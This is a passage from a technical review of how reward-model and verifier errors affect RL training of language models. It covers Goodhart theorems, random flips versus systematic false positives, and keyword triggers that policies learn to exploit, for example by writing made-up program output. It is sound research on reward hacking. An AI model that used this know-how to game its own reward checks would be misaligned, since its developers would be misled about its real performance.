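The error in the 1% example is far from Gaussian, but Gaussian noise is also enough to cause overoptimisation if its variance depends on the true reward.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse problems whose answers are either correct or wrong. Scores are Gaussian, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring answer is correct. With few samples, the means matter most. With many samples, the highest score comes from far out in the upper tail, where the group with the larger standard deviation dominates. If μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c, the success rate therefore rises at first as n grows, but eventually falls to zero.

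For example, let correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the true rewards are 1 and 0, the error has mean zero in both groups and differs only in its variance. The proxy prefers the correct answer in 73% of mixed pairs. If half of the policy's answers are correct, best-of-2 succeeds 61% of the time. Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers catch up at about

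n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

which is about 260 here. They call this a rough scale, and it is very rough: it approximates the highest of n standard normal draws by √(2 log n), which gives 3.3 at n = 260, while the true average is 2.8. Using exact averages, the best wrong answer catches up at about n = 2,700. Had the experimenter simulated the error with a single σ, the success rate would have risen towards 100%.

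Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The true reward is standard normal. The proxy adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 4 to responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. A high score is then more likely to come from a mediocre response with large positive noise than from an excellent response. The average true reward is 0.74 among responses that score at least 1, but only 0.32 among those that score at least 4. Kwa and colleagues state that this average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It tends to 1, because a response with a true reward of 1 needs less noise to pass the threshold than one with a true reward of 0. Their conclusion still holds, because the average would grow without limit if the noise were independent of the true reward.

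### Theorems on tails and dependence

Kwa and colleagues use examples like this one to test the limits of their theorems about how often extreme errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as Gaussian noise is.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence, by giving a tiny probability to responses with enormous errors. Suppose that errors above t have probability 1/t³. Raising the share of responses with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average proxy reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. With a standard Gaussian error, raising that share to one in a thousand would require about 500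 nats. The policy is otherwise unchanged, so its true reward need not improve, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The proof doesn't assume that error and true reward are independent. It shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics.

The reassuring result needs more assumptions. If the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true reward, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. (The formal statement omits independence, but the discussion makes clear that it is required.) The same contrast holds when selecting all responses above a threshold. The average true reward grows without limit if the errors are independent and light-tailed, but returns to its starting value if they are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

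Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores in the reward models they tested, so they suggest that dependence between error and true reward explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. They may well be right, but a fall in true reward under best-of-n isn't enough to show dependence. In the 1% example, the error is bounded and independent of quality, and the true reward still falls by almost half between n = 25 and n = 240. It does recover in the limit of extreme optimisation, which is the case the theorems describe, but n is finite in practice, and a developer who stops at n = 200 stops before the recovery.

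El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how well the proxy correlates with the true reward among the highest-scoring responses. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong when it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. With a Gaussian true reward and independent Gaussian noise, the correlation goes to zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. At s = 0.5 it is 0.89 over all responses and 0.53 within the top 1%. The average true reward keeps rising throughout, so a falling correlation among the highest-scoring responses is no evidence of overoptimisation.

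Heavy-tailed noise can undo the benefit of selecting high-reward responses, even when the noise is independent and tiny. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 and noise that follows a power law, with a standard deviation 1/256 of the true reward's. As selection on the noisy reward becomes stricter, the true reward of the selected responses first rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the average of unselected responses. Gaussian noise of that size would have almost no effect. If the true reward also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and selection works very well when the true reward's is.

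Their most troubling result drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. They construct an error that has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, yet strict enough selection drives the average true reward to minus infinity. This happens because worse responses have a heavier-tailed error, so the highest scores come from the worst responses. An experimenter who measured the mean and variance of the error separately for good and bad responses would find no difference. With Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, stricter selection would steadily improve the average true reward.

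In another simulation, the designers of a recommender system underestimate how addictive its content is. The proxy and the true objective have a correlation of 0.8 over 100,000 randomly drawn settings of the system. If the two were jointly Gaussian, optimising the proxy would achieve 80% of the possible gain in the true objective. But the setting with the highest proxy score has a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

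### Correlation alone isn't enough

An obvious repair to a Gaussian simulation is to keep the normal distribution and let the error correlate with the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what this does. Let the true reward have variance τ², the error variance σ², and their covariance be c. Among responses with a proxy score above a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately

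m · (τ² + c)/(τ² + σ² + 2c).

The covariance changes the slope, but the relation stays linear. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that τ² is larger than σ², which guarantees a positive slope. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, with τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and c = −1.5, true reward falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward.

But a negative slope means that c is below −τ², so the proxy is negatively correlated with the true reward and ranks fewer than half of all pairs correctly. With any jointly Gaussian proxy that has better than 50% accuracy, the average true reward under best-of-n rises with n, and no choice of covariance can make it rise and then fall. Simulating overoptimisation therefore requires a joint distribution that is not Gaussian, for instance one with a rare feature or a variance that depends on quality.

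When c is positive, the proxy exaggerates the difference between good and bad responses, which inflates its scores but also improves its ranking. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, raising c from 0 to 0.2 lowers the slope from 0.80 to 0.73, so each point of proxy reward corresponds to less true reward. Yet best-of-n keeps 93% of the possible gain instead of 89%. The same correlation can therefore look harmful in a comparison at equal proxy score and helpful in a comparison at equal n.

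Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the true reward is smaller. With this error, strict selection drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a lighter tail links large errors more closely to bad responses. Lighter tails are usually a good sign, so an experimenter who measures only how heavy the tail is can misjudge the danger.

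### Errors that do no harm, or some good

Some systematic errors don't hurt the policy. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on policy-gradient training and find that some make no difference and others speed up training. Their proofs cover the simplified policy described above, with a single prompt and exact gradients.

An error in a response's proxy reward is usually harmless if that reward stays below the policy's average. The response then has a negative advantage and generally loses probability, however large the error. The exceptions are the best responses, which training should favour, and responses that share features with highly rewarded ones.

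Errors on very rare responses also do little harm at first, because the formula multiplies each response's influence by its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only on a sufficiently rare set of responses train nearly the same policy. However, the permitted probability of that set is very small and shrinks exponentially with training time. With feature vectors of length 1, rewards that differ by up to 2 and one unit of training time, the proof guarantees policies within 1% of each other (in total variation distance) only if the set's probability is below one in two million, so the guarantee does not cover errors on a feature that appears in 1% of responses.

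An error can help by keeping the policy away from mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is then −0.44. If no two responses share features, each one's log-probability changes (again up to a shared constant) in proportion to its probability times its advantage. This product is 0.014 for the best response and 0.37, about 26 times as large, for the mediocre one, so the mediocre response gains probability much faster. Once it has nearly all the probability, the gradient almost vanishes and the policy can keep producing it for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its advantage is slightly negative and probability moves to the best response instead. Shang and colleagues prove that the time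 saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough.

The same effect appeared when Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. Giving half a point for each instruction followed sometimes taught the policy only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it followed both taught it both. This happened when the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other. When it initially followed both about equally often, the two rewards generally worked similarly well.

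Fresh Gaussian noise can't reproduce such benefits, because it leaves the expected reward of the mediocre response at 0.8. Pairwise accuracy counts harmful, harmless and helpful mistakes equally, which also weakens the case for using it to choose σ. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared each reward model's accuracy with the gain in true reward, as judged by another reward model. Accuracy predicted the gain poorly. The prediction usually improved when they stopped counting a misordered pair as an error if the worse response scored below the policy's average, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

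## What happens when random and systematic errors are injected into the same training?

Random errors mostly slow training down, while systematic errors can halt it early or destroy the policy's ability to do the task, even when they are initially less common than the random ones. The most direct evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on arithmetic with an exact checker, then repeated the training with different kinds of error added to the checker's verdicts. The checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the random errors flipped the reward instead of adding Gaussian noise to it. The results therefore apply to Gaussian noise only to the extent that it resembles random flips.

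### Flips as a form of additive noise

Suppose a verifier rejects a random share a of the correct answers and accepts a random share b of the wrong ones. Its reward then equals

b + J · true reward + ε, with J = 1 − a − b,

where ε averages zero both for correct answers and for wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes b, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any positive factor J. The advantages are therefore the same as if the experimenter had added zero-mean noise of ε/J to the true reward.

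If both error rates equal f, the noise has the same variance for correct and wrong answers. In large groups the flips then shrink the average advantage exactly as Gaussian noise would with

σ = √(f(1 − f)) / (1 − 2f).

This gives σ ≈ 0.38 for 10% flips, 0.67 for 20%, 1.15 for 30% and 2.4 for 40%. These values match only the average advantage. To match how often a correct answer ranks above a wrong one under 10% flips, σ has to be about 0.55, as calculated earlier.

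The analogy has limits. If the two error rates differ, so does the variance of ε for correct and wrong answers, and no single σ fits every prompt. If the rates add up to more than 1, J is negative and training favours wrong answers, which zero-mean Gaussian noise of any size never does on average. In a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, flips shrink the expected gap between correct and wrong answers, but fresh Gaussian noise doesn't. If that method has a KL penalty of strength β, flips have the same effect on the optimal policy as raising the penalty to β/J.

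Random flips do share the property of Gaussian noise that matters most here: they contain no pattern that the policy could learn.

### Speed or outcome?

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with random flips. In its simplest model, the policy answers a prompt either correctly or wrongly, and x is the probability of a wrong answer.

1. Correct answers have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by J/σᵣ, where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the flipped rewards.
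2. The policy gradient lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer at a rate proportional to x(1 − x) · J/σᵣ.
3. A change in the log-odds changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, so x falls at a rate proportional to (J/σᵣ) · [x(1 − x)]².

The sign of this rate depends only on J, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. If J is positive, x falls towards zero, and if J is negative, x rises towards 1. If J is zero, training has no direction. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

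They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That holds for a prompt the policy answers correctly half the time, but the delay grows as the policy improves, because GRPO loses more of its signal to noise on prompts that are nearly solved. If we integrate the formula for a verifier that flips 25% of all rewards, we find that the policy needs about 2.4 times as many updates as usual to get from 50% to 90% correct, and about five times as many to get to 99%. A run of fixed length can therefore end with clearly worse performance even if the theory is correct.

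The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems with no KL penalty. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
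| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. Equal final accuracy is only a prediction, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer runs would do.

At J = 0.3, rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones, as the formula predicts for a weak policy. If 13% of the answers are correct, J/σᵣ is more than twice as large with only false negatives as with only false positives, because false negatives affect only the few correct answers. The formula predicts the opposite ranking for a policy that is right 90% of the time.

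The collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to explain. According to the formula, the policy should have deteriorated less than a seventh as fast as it initially improved at J = 0.7, yet it lost nearly all of its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew long enough to hit the length limit and so received zero reward, which added non-random false negatives.

### Why some experiments find lasting losses

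Published estimates of how many randomly flipped rewards training can tolerate differ widely. According to Egashira and colleagues, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random with little loss, whereas Cai and colleagues found larger losses but recovered them with a correction that amounts to changing the learning rate. Differences in training length and learning rate could produce this disagreement even if random flips had the same effect on the gradient in every study.

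A KL penalty can turn the delay into a permanent loss. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, whose main contribution is an algorithm to correct for flips, models training as a series of rounds. In each round, the policy becomes the best one for the current advantages and the KL penalty, and the odds of a correct answer are then

starting odds · exp(J/(β·σᵣ)).

The paper proves that the success rate settles at a lower value with flips than without them. The size of the drop depends heavily on β. If the starting policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time and the verifier flips 20% of all rewards, repeating the formula at β = 0.5 leads to a success rate of about 76%, compared with nearly 100% without flips. At β = 0.1, the success rate approaches 100% either way. The analysis by Rad and colleagues gives the same kind of result when they add a KL penalty, so the two theories don't conflict.

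A wrong answer key does a different kind of harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose stored answers were all wrong and came from the model's own mistakes. Compared with training on correct keys, accuracy after three passes over the data was 9.0% lower on the MATH-500 benchmark and 8.5% to 10% lower on two sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

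In an earlier experiment, reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained on such keys and scored within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang rechecked the experiment's data using GPT-5 Pro, along with a second model as judge and some manual inspection, and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Removing the problems with those keys left 12,769.

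They also object that random flips are a poor model of practice, because most verifiers are deterministic programs. The theory of Rad and colleagues helps explain why this matters. If a verifier flips 40% of rewards at random, J is 0.2 on every prompt, so the policy still learns something from every prompt on average. If 40% of the prompts have wrong answer keys, J is 1 on the prompts with correct keys. On a prompt with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answer in the key, so J is negative every time that prompt is used.

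So either random or systematic errors can do more harm at the same error rate. Flipping half of all rewards at random leaves J at zero everywhere, and accuracy in the Python experiment hardly changed. When half of the problems have wrong keys, the policy can still learn correctly from the other half. In that setting, five modified versions of GRPO ended 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO with clean keys. The drop was already 1.5% with 10% wrong keys, and it grew steadily as the share of wrong keys rose.

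Wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes are especially easy to learn, since the model already tends to produce them. Its average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the right ones. Using random integers as keys did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. The formula doesn't explain that result, because hardly any response should match a random integer, and a group whose rewards are all zero has no effect on the policy.

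Zhu and Kang also found that naturally occurring errors in training data reduced accuracy. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set of questions paired with database queries, and corrected the 62% that had errors. Several models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected set.

### Random and systematic errors on one task

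These experiments differ in task, model and training length as well as in the type of error. Egashira and colleagues compared types of error while holding the other three fixed. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each of the 500 steps used 64 new problems with four responses each, so no problem appeared twice and it made no difference whether the noise was fresh or frozen.

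They injected five kinds of error, one at a time:

- Random flips rejected a fixed share of correct answers or accepted a fixed share of wrong ones.
- A format error rejected correct answers that used a certain LaTeX bracket, or in another version those that lacked it.
- A language error rejected every correct answer written in English.
- A near-miss error accepted wrong results whose distance from the true one was less than 10%, or less than 100%, of its size.
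- A keyword error accepted any response that contained "Certainly", or in another run "python".

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems, with 16 responses to each.

| Error in the training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, 20% of wrong answers accepted | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random, 50% of wrong answers accepted | 82.2 | 87.4 |
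| Random, 20% of correct answers rejected | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random, 50% of correct answers rejected | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Correct answers with the bracket rejected | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Correct answers without the bracket rejected | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Near misses within 10% accepted | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Near misses within 100% accepted | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Responses with "Certainly" accepted | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Responses with "python" accepted | 0.6 | 2.0 |

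Egashira and colleagues say random flips delay learning but lead to similar final performance. That fits Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points, better than OLMo, which lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false positives did far more damage than any of the random errors. Even the mildest lowered Qwen's score by 16 points and OLMo's by 39.

The plateaus are also only a modest improvement on what Qwen can reach without this training. Sampling the untrained model at a lower temperature, which makes it favour its more likely words, raises its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. Training with near-miss or "Certainly" errors brings it to between 64% and 69%.

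Systematic false negatives behaved much like random ones. A policy that loses its reward for using a bracket can stop using it, after which the checker works properly. The language error was the extreme case, since it initially rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify the text. Accuracy then rose for both models, though later than usual.

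False positives reward the policy for producing the trigger more often. In the near-miss runs, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all responses then had a reward of 1, so the advantages were close to zero and the policy stopped improving.

The "python" runs contradict the rule that a positive J guarantees learning. The keyword checker never rejects a correct answer, so its true-positive rate is 1 and J can't fall below zero, no matter how many wrong answers it accepts. Accuracy still collapsed, because the rule assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, while in these runs the policy can shift toward the kind of wrong answer the checker accepts.

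The results were similar with two other algorithms and across three random seeds. They also held in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all the triggers were artificial, and all the runs used one arithmetic task.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

Both keyword errors give full reward to any response containing the trigger word, but they changed the policies' answers in different ways. With "Certainly", the policies mostly started with that word and then worked through the problem correctly. With "python", they wrote something resembling a program, followed it with a made-up output and gave that output as the answer. The behaviour a policy learns therefore depends on what else tends to appear with the trigger word.

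Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage. They compute each response's group-relative advantage from the true reward and average it over all responses that contain the trigger. In a group of four where only the first answer is correct, the true advantages are about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. This group contributes +1.73 if only the first response contains the trigger, and −0.58 if only the second does. A positive average means that responses with the trigger are better than the others in their groups.

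To test the measure, they sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-token sequences that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. Excluding sequences with digits or symbols left 149 candidates. They used all 30 candidates with a positive conditional advantage and a quarter of the 119 with a negative one as triggers for false positives, each in a separate training run. The table shows four examples.

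| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The trigger's frequency is roughly the initial false-positive rate, since the checker accepts every wrong answer that contains the trigger. "To the result" and "reason step by" therefore caused about the same number of errors at the start, but one policy ended at 68%, while the other learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering it and ended at 2%. Accepting a random 50% of wrong answers lowered OLMo's score by only 6 points.

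Triggers with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because training on correct answers also made them more common. When the conditional advantage was negative, frequent triggers led to collapse and rare ones mostly disappeared.

A trigger can disappear during training even if the checker always rewards it. A response with the trigger never has a negative advantage under the proxy, but it can still lose probability if other rewarded responses gain it faster. In the formula of Shang and colleagues, a response's influence on training is proportional to its current probability, so correct answers can crowd out a rare trigger before the policy learns to exploit it. This would explain why "let me verify" was harmless at a frequency of 5.9% while "reason step by" was ruinous at 12.8%.

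The same verifier can therefore be safe for one policy and harmful to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. Accepting near misses only stalled the base models, but it made the Instruct model's accuracy fall at nearly every tolerance tested, probably because that model could already produce nearly correct answers.

The near-miss errors are an even clearer case of fewer errors doing more harm. Egashira and colleagues cut the accepted interval in half, keeping only the part above or below the true answer. This verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided interval pushes the policy towards overestimating or underestimating. For example, if the true answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that calculates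 imprecisely does best by aiming at 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the policy does better by aiming at 105, which is wrong.

Some systematic errors are hard to exploit and behave more like random noise. One checker accepted any response whose length fell within a certain interval. For most intervals, it accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training, and the policy learned with a delay. It accepted about half of the wrong answers when the interval was wide or lay near 300 tokens, the policy's normal answer length.

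Making the trigger unreliable also reduces the damage. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, the policies no longer collapsed completely, although Qwen's accuracy fell at first and recovered after about step 100. At 50%, training was close to normal. When the trigger always works, a wrong answer that includes it earns as much as a correct one. At 80%, that wrong answer earns 0.8 on average, while a correct answer still earns 1. Adding randomness to a systematic error may therefore remove the incentive that makes the error harmful.

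Using the exact checker at every tenth step largely repaired the runs that would have levelled off, but the "python" runs needed it at every second step. The policies usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then gave every response the same reward, so only the exact checker provided a training signal.

### A fixed bump in a continuous reward

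Most of these experiments use verifiers with two possible rewards, but the same contrast exists for continuous rewards. The bell-shaped bump mentioned earlier in connection with *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* resembles a keyword error, but it is triggered by a region of actions instead of a keyword. The algorithm in that paper controls simulated robots and uses a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward of each action. The algorithm trains the policy to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(α · predicted reward), where α is a constant.

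The critic learns the average reward for each action, so with enough data, fresh Gaussian noise should largely disappear from its predictions. More data can't remove the systematic bump, because it is part of the average. The bump also accumulates over time, so with a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the bump's region can raise a policy's predicted future reward by up to 100 times the bump's height.

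The algorithm also rescales the critic's gradient to a fixed length before using it to move the policy. Only the gradient's direction then matters, so even a low bump could attract the policy wherever the true reward is nearly flat. Fresh noise can also do some harm, because during the critic's training the algorithm samples several actions and keeps the one with the highest prediction, which favours actions that the critic still overrates by chance.

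### Four arrangements of the same error rate

Random errors can also differ in how many rewards they affect at once. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared four arrangements of errors, using 374 short Python problems for training and 90 for validation. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that the program passes. GRPO sampled 16 programs per problem. Every test result had a 10% chance of being wrong in all four arrangements, which differed in how the errors were shared. The table gives the final validation score by the true tests, with the number of training runs in brackets.

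| What each random flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test for one program | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

For both models, errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that differed between programs. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were few runs, and GLM4 had only one run each for three of the four arrangements.

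The first arrangement is simple enough to analyse exactly. Reversing all the results changes every reward in the group from r to 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. With a flip probability f, the average advantage is

(1 − f) · A − f · A = (1 − 2f) · A,

where A is the advantage without noise. At f = 0.1 the policy therefore keeps 80% of its learning signal on every problem. This differs from a prompt-level offset, which GRPO cancels completely.

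Independent flips give the same expected rewards, but GRPO normalises each group's rewards after the flips, so the flips weaken the signal more on some problems than on others. If we treat each program as either right or wrong and assume a large group, the earlier formula gives the share of the signal that remains after 10% independent flips. It is also 80% when half of the programs are correct, but only 62% when 90% are correct and 26% when 99% are.

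The contrast is greatest when all 16 programs in a group are correct. Reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the policy doesn't change. Independent flips make the rewards unequal in 81% of cases, and GRPO then rewards some correct programs and penalises others for no reason. All-correct groups are probably common late in training, because the policies in this experiment reach scores near 0.9.

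Plesner and colleagues present the algebra as a reason to study the structure of noise, not as proof that shared errors are better. The algebra describes the average gradient before clipping and assumes that every response contains code. Responses without a code block received a penalty of −0.25 that the noise never changed, so even the noisiest runs had a reliable signal about format.

The experiment also drew new noise each time a problem came up. At 48 problems per step and about 260 steps, training visited each problem about 33 times and reversed its rewards on only about three of those visits. A real checker that fails on a prompt because of its stored answer would probably fail on all 33. So we can't assume that the strong within-group correlation Xin measured is as harmless as the shared flips in this experiment.

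With more runs of the whole-group arrangement on Qwen3 8B, the average score at two late evaluations was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at 20% noise, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. At 50% the average was 0.355, and scores varied widely between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 20% noise and no noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

A further test was meant to show whether false positives or false negatives are worse, but its design made this impossible. For each group, the program marked every passed test as failed with probability a and, independently, marked every failed test as passed with probability b. If only one of these happens, all the rewards in the group are equal and the advantages are zero. If both happen, the advantages reverse. The comparison fails because, setting aside the format penalty, swapping a and b doesn't change the probabilities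 of these outcomes. With a = b = 0.1, this design preserves the advantages in 81% of groups, reverses them in 1% and erases them in 18%, whereas the first arrangement, at the same error rate, preserves them in 90% and reverses them in 10%. The average is 0.8A in both cases, but the variance in this design is half that of the first arrangement.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With Qwen3 30B-A3B as the judge, the policy reached a final score of 0.869, close to the 0.884 of clean training. With the smaller Qwen3 4B, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, lower than with random flips of 40% of the groups. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passed tests, but more of the tests that the smaller one marked as passed had actually failed. As training continued, the smaller judge's scores rose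 while the true score fell, as happens in overoptimisation. Each judge was used in only one run and scored a different policy's programs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the judges' error rates from that of the kinds of error they made.

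## Does a Gaussian model predict optimisation against a learned reward model?

Independent Gaussian noise can explain why a learned reward model improves the policy less than its scores suggest, but it can't explain why further optimisation often makes the policy worse. Experiments with learned reward models have found both effects. Nearly all of them use a second reward model as the true reward, so their results also depend on which model the experimenter chooses.

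### The gold-model design

Gao and colleagues' design replaces the human with a large "gold" reward model and trains a smaller proxy on its labels. Best-of-n or PPO then optimises the proxy's score, and the gold model scores the resulting responses. The optimiser has no access to the gold scores.

The gold model always prefers the response it scores higher, so the labels contain no random mistakes. The proxy's errors come only from its smaller size, limited data and training method. The design can therefore test whether a learned model's errors behave like noise even when no noise was added.

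### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. The last column of the table gives the straight line that independent Gaussian noise implies.

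| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning | Independent Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) | d · √2·τ/√(1 + s²) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) | no peak |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) | no peak |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) | never |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

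The decline is gentler in reinforcement learning. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its peak gain. But reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence to achieve the same gain, so distances are hard to compare between the two methods. The two gold curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of d.

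Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

For best-of-n, the gain under the Gaussian model is nearly, but not exactly, linear in d. In units of τ/√(1 + s²), the gain per unit of d rises from 1.28 at n = 2 to 1.33 at n = 1,000. Fitting the best-of-n formula to simulated data would therefore give a slightly negative β at any noise level. An experimenter can choose σ to match α, but no σ gives the positive β that Gao and colleagues measured.

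Changing the reward model's size also has a different effect from changing the noise. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit proxy reward models of every size with the same α, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Simulating a smaller reward model by raising σ would instead lower the slope and leave the curvature unchanged.

### Which part of the curve could be noise?

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart, the effect of independent noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would learn to prefer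 length, even in answers that are already too long.

Gao and colleagues give one reason to doubt that the difference in slopes measures noise. Length and quality may be correlated only because informative answers tend to be longer, in which case selecting for length doesn't improve quality. They call this causal Goodhart and expect it to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so a systematic error can lower α too.

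Second, they rescaled each proxy after the experiments so that its score differences matched the gold model's confidence in its preferences. If the errors were independent Gaussian noise with s = 1, the original proxy score would rise twice as fast as the gold score, and rescaling would roughly halve the proxy score, removing most of the difference. Such noise would not easily explain any large difference that remains.

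Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run of total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β·d·log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, retraining the reward model between rounds reduces the drop in gold score from the β term but leaves the α term unchanged.

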